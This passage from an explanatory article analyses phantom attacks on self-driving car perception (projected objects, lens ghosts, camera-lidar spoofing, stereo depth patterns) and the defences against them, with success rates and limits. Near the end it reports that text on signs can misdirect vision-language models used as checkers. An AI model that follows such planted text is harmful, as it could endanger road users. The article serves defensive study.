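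| Adaptive, light over a wide area | Boxes and speeds | 96.9% |

The fourth row matters most for phantoms because it simulates a powerful projector. The attacker could alter so much of the scene that they could shift the box as well as change its label. Man and colleagues report that 62.7% of these attacks both changed the label and escaped detection, but their formula gives 51% (0.881 × 0.576).

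The car's own speed helps show how fast the object ahead is moving. If the car travels at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and the object stays the same distance ahead, the object is also moving at 13.4 metres per second, which is faster than any sprinter. An attacker who can make the box tall and thin still cannot easily make the car in front slow to walking pace.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The tests without speeds used real videos and five kinds of object, while the tests with speeds used the Carla driving simulator and three kinds. The rise from 85.7% to 99.4% therefore reflects the change of test as well as the added speed data. The false alarm rate was also higher in the simulator, at about 8%.

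The researchers then mounted a television on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a second car. In some tests they used a projector in the second car instead of the television. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, so by the 5% rule used earlier, its true rate could be as low as 87%. Both misses involved ordinary pictures of people with the vehicles moving at 2 mph, a believable speed for a pedestrian. PercepGuard also caught every adaptive attack, but these used only the small patches, which it had nearly always caught in the earlier test. Neither vehicle was running driving software, and the researchers analysed the videos afterwards.

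The group compared PercepGuard with NIC, a defence that looks for unusual activity inside an image classifier. NIC could not detect real pictures of people placed over a car, because such pictures produce normal activity. Any defence that looks only for signs of a computed pattern would also miss them.

Other teams have had less success with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a competing defence, tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which cars were labelled as pedestrians and reported an F1 score of 0.781. This score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The rates first reported for PercepGuard would give a score of 0.97 if there were equal numbers of attacked and normal objects. The attack in *FlyTrap* (2025), aimed at camera systems that follow a chosen target, cut PercepGuard's detection rate to 2.8%, which is below its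 false alarm rate. That test used only the boxes, so it does not show that the stronger version, which also uses speeds, would fail.

### Phantoms that stand still or soon disappear

PercepGuard's best results are for false objects on moving vehicles. A stop sign that travels along the road at 20 mph is obviously wrong, but one projected on a wall stays still, as a real sign would. If the car approaches the wall at 13.4 metres per second, it approaches the sign at the same speed, so nothing about the sign's motion would lead the check to reject it. The same is true of a stop sign shown on a billboard or an image of a pedestrian projected on a wall.

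A person projected flat on the road should be easier to catch. If the camera is *c* metres above the road and the picture is *L* metres long and starts *d* metres ahead, it takes up as much of the view as an upright object at that distance with a height of

*c* × *L* ÷ (*d* + *L*).

For a camera 1.4 m up and a picture 4 m long, this gives a height of 23 cm at 20 m and 62 cm at 5 m. A real person would be much taller and would not grow as the car approached. PercepGuard's four numbers could be used to detect this difference, but Man and colleagues did not test a picture on the road.

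A phantom that appears for a split second leaves little time for its apparent height to change. The car in the Tesla pedestrian test was travelling at 29 km/h, so it would cover 3.4 m in 416 milliseconds, and the picture's apparent height would rise from 23 cm to 27 cm. In a camera that shows a 1 m object at 20 m as 50 pixels tall, the box around the picture would end up only about 2 pixels taller than the box around an object with a constant height of 23 cm. Ordinary errors in drawing the box could hide that difference, although the implausible height would still be a clue.

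Man and colleagues found that PercepGuard needed about five frames, which they convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their test videos ran at five frames a second, so those frames covered almost a full second of movement. At that rate, a 416-millisecond phantom appears in two or three frames, and a 125-millisecond phantom appears in at most one. A faster camera would supply more frames but with less movement between them, so the study does not show that five would be enough at 30 frames a second.

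The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes other checks over time. One treats an object as suspect if it keeps appearing and disappearing. A phantom shown once would pass this check, and a rule against any sudden disappearance could act only after the phantom had gone, when the car might already be braking. Another method turns parts of the highway code into conditions that the software can test. *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, combines several kinds of reasoning to detect false labels, which would reduce the dependence on movement.

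### Finding a ghost on top of an object

Lens injection needs a different check because the false image forms inside the camera. The 2023 extension of GhostImage, *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures*, proposes checking whether a lens ghost overlaps a detected object. The sun and street lamps also produce ghosts, so the method uses consistency across space and time to remove false alarms. For example, an accidental ghost moves across the picture as the car turns and should stay on the same object only by coincidence.

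In the worst case, the method had an equal error rate of 5%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it missed 5% of attacks and raised a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases. If harmless ghosts overlapped objects 20 times during a night drive, that rate would produce about one false alarm. A manufacturer could reduce false alarms by choosing a stricter threshold, but the method would then miss more attacks.

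A lens hood would block some of the light from outside the camera's view, but not light from a projector within it. A second camera should also help, because a ghost image in one lens won't necessarily appear in the other. It would not be a complete defence, though, because *DoubleStar* (2022) describes using lens flare to attack stereo cameras, which measure depth with two lenses.

### Rules for combining sensors

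With several sensors, a designer must choose how much agreement the car needs before it brakes. Suppose that in one reading a camera misses 1% of real people in the road, a radar misses 20% and a lidar misses 2%. A projected pedestrian fools the camera 90% of the time, while the radar and lidar each report an obstacle there by mistake 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the possible rules give these results:

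| The car brakes if | Phantoms that cause braking | Real people missed |
|---|---|---|
| The camera reports a person | 90% | 1% |
| Either the camera or the radar reports one | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| Both the camera and the radar report one | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Any of the three sensors reports one | 90.2% | 0.004% |
| At least two of the three report one | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| All three report one | 0.009% | 22.4% |

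The rates are invented, but the pattern is general. A car that brakes when any sensor detects an obstacle brakes for almost every phantom, and one that waits until all its sensors detect it misses many people. If a fleet met 10,000 real people in the road for every phantom, requiring detection by both camera and radar would prevent about one needless stop but miss 2,060 more people than braking for either sensor. Later readings would catch many of those people, but no manufacturer could accept that tradeoff.

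With a third sensor, the two-out-of-three rule rejects more phantoms and misses fewer people than the camera alone. This supports Charlie Miller's argument, described earlier, that cars with lidar can reject phantoms without missing more people. Heavy rain or fog can impair the camera and the lidar together, so their errors are not independent and the real benefit would be smaller.

Software can also weigh the readings instead of counting them. Suppose the odds that a person is standing at a certain point are 1 to 100 before any reading, and that in ordinary traffic the camera reports a nonexistent person once in 1,000 readings. A camera report multiplies the odds by 990 (0.99 ÷ 0.001), to about 10 to 1 in favour of a person. If the radar then detects nothing, the odds fall only to 2 to 1, because radar often misses people. If the lidar, rather than the radar, detects nothing, they fall to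 1 to 5.

A car that weighs evidence this way would brake for a phantom despite its radar, even without the kind of special policy suspected at Tesla. It might well brake at odds of 1 to 5 too. The calculation fails under attack because it uses the camera's ordinary error rate, while a projector can make the camera err almost every time.

Only the camera can read a sign. Radar captures far too little detail. Lidar can expose a sign projected on a flat wall, but its points are usually too far apart for it to read numbers, so a false number on a real panel would pass the check. For example, if a lidar takes a reading every 0.1 degrees, its points are 9 cm apart at 50 m, which is wider than the strokes of the digits on an ordinary speed-limit sign.

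### False readings in the camera and lidar together

The all-sensors rule works because a projector that fools the camera does not affect the lidar. If an attacker could fool each sensor 90% of the time, both would report the phantom in 81% of attempts. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026), Khan and Hasan simulated such an attack. They assumed an infrared picture for the camera and a false signal for the lidar, timed and placed so that both sensors reported the same object.

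The researchers simulated the attack by editing 400 recorded scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and built no attack hardware. They added a picture of a car or a pedestrian to each image and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data, 20 to 40 m ahead. They counted an attempt as a success if PointPillars, a detection model, found the right kind of object in the intended place with a confidence above 0.5.

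The model accepted 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, or 85.5% overall. Its average confidence was 0.75 for the cars and 0.56 for the pedestrians. The pedestrian average is just above the threshold, so a system that required 0.6 would have rejected many of the false pedestrians.

The experiment gives little evidence that agreement between the sensors caused these results. PointPillars was designed for lidar points alone, although Khan and Hasan describe a version that first attaches image information to each point. They report no test with only the false points or only the false picture, so the points alone might have fooled the model 85% of the time, with the picture contributing nothing. The objects also came from other KITTI scenes, so the model may simply have recognised realistic data.

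Doing this to a moving car would be much harder. The lidar used for KITTI completes ten scans a second, so a car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 m between scans. The attacker would have to keep both false signals in the same place as the car moved, while sunlight weakened the infrared picture. Zhang and colleagues add that lidar attacks can create only a limited number of points over a narrow angle, and that false objects within 5 m remain difficult to create against modern sensors. They consider a false moving object further away more practical, because the car may predict that the object will cross its path. Khan and Hasan tested single scenes without a tracker or planner, and did not test a defence.

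### Repeating patterns and depth from two cameras

A stereo camera could in principle show that a projected pedestrian is flat. It takes two pictures from slightly different positions and measures how far each detail shifts between them. With the cameras *B* metres apart and a focal length of *f* pixels,

distance = *f* × *B* ÷ shift.

If *f* is 1,000 and the cameras are 12 cm apart, an object at 10 m shifts by 12 pixels. The software finds the shift by matching small patches of one picture to the other, which is difficult when a pattern repeats. If stripes repeat every 4 pixels, a patch also matches at shifts of 8 and 16 pixels, which correspond to distances of 15 m and 7.5 m.

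*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple repeating patterns let an attacker finely control the distance a stereo camera measures. The researchers trace the weakness to how these cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. They tested two standard matching methods, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras. With one of the commercial cameras, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m further away or 12 m closer.

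The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used automated-driving framework in a real driving setting. The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of that vehicle appear too close. Simulations extended the result to 40 km/h. The attack makes a system misjudge the distance to a real object, whereas a phantom adds a false object. It shows that such a brief projection can cause braking in systems that measure depth as well as in those that recognise shapes.

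Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed one based on similarity scores, which measure how well two patches match. An ordinary patch should have one clear best match, while a repeating pattern has several that are almost as good. For traditional methods, the proposed software detects this ambiguity and avoids choosing a wrong depth, while for neural networks the team changed the models. The University of Florida reports tests in simulation and on a real vehicle but gives no success rate. Fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker, so the remedy would be useful even without attacks, but it could also leave the car without a depth reading for a real fence.

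Such patterns may not always work easily. In the earlier *DepthVanish* (2025), Xing, Cao and colleagues found that simply repeated textures performed poorly as physical patches, even though they had worked in digital tests. This may not conflict with the projection result, because the two teams used different patterns and only one projected them as light. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2025) also describes a physical attack on stereo depth in driving, so evidence of the weakness comes from more than one experiment.

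A fault in only one of the two cameras can have a similar effect. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, a commercial stereo camera with one scratched lens measured a surface as 2 m away when it was actually 21 m away. Removing flare from the image reduced the error but risked deleting real details. General image enhancement sometimes increased the error, and a model trained to resist earlier attacks failed against new ones.

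Even without an attack, a stereo pair of cameras often cannot determine whether a scene is flat. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) used cameras 63 mm apart to test depth estimates for 404 photographs, some of which included pictures on a screen. Twelve depth networks were fooled in 33.4% of cases overall. The stereo pair could determine whether the scene was flat in only a minority of photographs, and gave no answer for the rest. Distance is part of the difficulty. With the same focal length as before, moving a surface from 20 m to 21 m changes the shift between the two images by only 0.15 pixels. A car could use cameras further apart, or compare pictures taken as it moves.

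### Checking a sign against an outside record

A record of which signs exist may be the best independent evidence about a sign. Nassi and colleagues proposed several checks of this kind in their 2019 Mobileye paper but described no test of them. The table lists each proposal with its practical requirements.

| Check | What it confirms | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map or shared sign database | A sign of this kind is on record here | Surveys, updates and a data connection | Old data, temporary signs, false location |
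| Signed code on the sign | An authority issued this sign for this place | A code on every sign and secure keys | False location, stolen keys, dirt or damage |
| Lidar check for a solid sign | A physical panel exists | Lidar in every car | A physical fake |
| Radio message from the roadside | An approved transmitter sent the limit | Transmitters, power and secure keys | Jamming, a hacked transmitter, false location |

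Maps are the easiest check to introduce because many cars already have one, but the car still needs a rule for when the map and camera disagree. If it always follows the lower speed limit, it rejects a false 90 sign in a 30 zone but accepts a false 30 sign on a motorway. If it always follows the map, it ignores a real 50 sign at new roadworks.

Real changes to road signs would greatly outnumber attacks. If 1% of signs are missing from the map and a car passes 500 signs a day, it will find five real unmapped signs a day and might never encounter a phantom. Treating every unmapped sign as false would therefore be wrong almost every time. The milder response suggested for doubtful GhostBusters results would suit unmapped signs better.

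A database built from other drivers' reports would stay more current, but if ten cars reported the same projected sign, the database might list it as a new sign. Nassi and colleagues note that such a system needs internet access and is exposed to cyberattacks.

Signed codes provide stronger evidence. In the proposal, each sign carries a QR code containing the sign's type, its coordinates and a digital signature. An authority creates the signature with a secret key, and any car can check it with the matching public key. An attacker can copy a code but cannot alter it without invalidating the signature. If the attacker displayed a copy in another town, its coordinates would not match the car's location, so the attacker would also have to feed the car a false satellite position. A copy displayed a few metres from the original could pass, since ordinary satellite positions are not exact.

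The camera also has to read the code in time. A code large enough to hold the message and a modern signature might be 37 squares wide. If the code were 30 cm across, each square would be 8 mm wide. A camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels that needs at least two pixels per square could read it from about 8 m. A car at 50 km/h needs 19 m to stop under firm braking, so the check would come too late for a stop sign. It would be more useful for a speed limit, which applies only once the car reaches the sign. Larger codes or sharper cameras would increase the range.

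Until every sign had a code, cars would have to accept signs without one, so an attacker could still project an ordinary sign. If cars rejected signs without codes before then, they would ignore real ones. Temporary signs would need codes with the right location and an expiry date, issued as quickly as road crews put the signs up.

Nassi and colleagues expect future signs and traffic lights to send instructions directly to cars by radio. Projected signs would not affect cars that rely on these messages instead of their cameras. But if an attacker jammed the signal, a car that falls back on its camera would become vulnerable again.

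Vehicles could also share what their sensors detect. This would help most against lens injection, which affects only one car's camera, and would not help against a projection on a wall. A signature on the shared data shows who sent it but not whether it is true. *GCP* (2025) describes an attack where a malicious vehicle sends subtle false data about areas where the receiving car is least certain. The attack got past checks that compare vehicles at a single moment. The proposed defence also examines how the shared scene changes over time, and the researchers tested it on V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset.

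### Vision-language models as context checkers

A vision-language model processes pictures and text together and can answer questions about a scene. Such a model might flag a speed-limit sign on a tree as out of place without needing thousands of labelled examples of phantoms. It would be a broader version of GhostBusters' context check.

*3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) tested a related use of a vision-language model. It found that flat pictures and other illusions of depth fooled leading depth-estimation methods, whether they used one camera, two cameras or several views. It then used the model's general knowledge of scenes to weigh the single-camera estimate against the stereo one, and this combined method performed best in its tests. The result supports using such a model to choose between conflicting measurements. However, a false road sign is a different problem from a depth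 illusion, and the paper does not show that the model could reject a false sign within a fraction of a second.

A checker that interprets text also gives attackers a new way to mislead it. In CHAI, a 2026 study, text on signs misdirected vision-language models. An attacker who controls a billboard could display a false stop sign with words meant to influence the model checking it. GhostBusters and PercepGuard do not have this weakness because they do not take written instructions.

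The two studies gave the models different tasks, so the success of one does not refute the other. An attacker gains less by fooling a model that only chooses between two depth estimates than by fooling one that decides where a vehicle should go. Designers could limit the checker to a few fixed answers, or cover any text in the picture beforehand. Covering the text would suit a check for a misplaced pedestrian, but checking whether a speed limit suits the road requires reading the number. Researchers could test this directly by showing the same checker ordinary phantoms, phantoms with misleading text, and real signs, and counting its errors on each.
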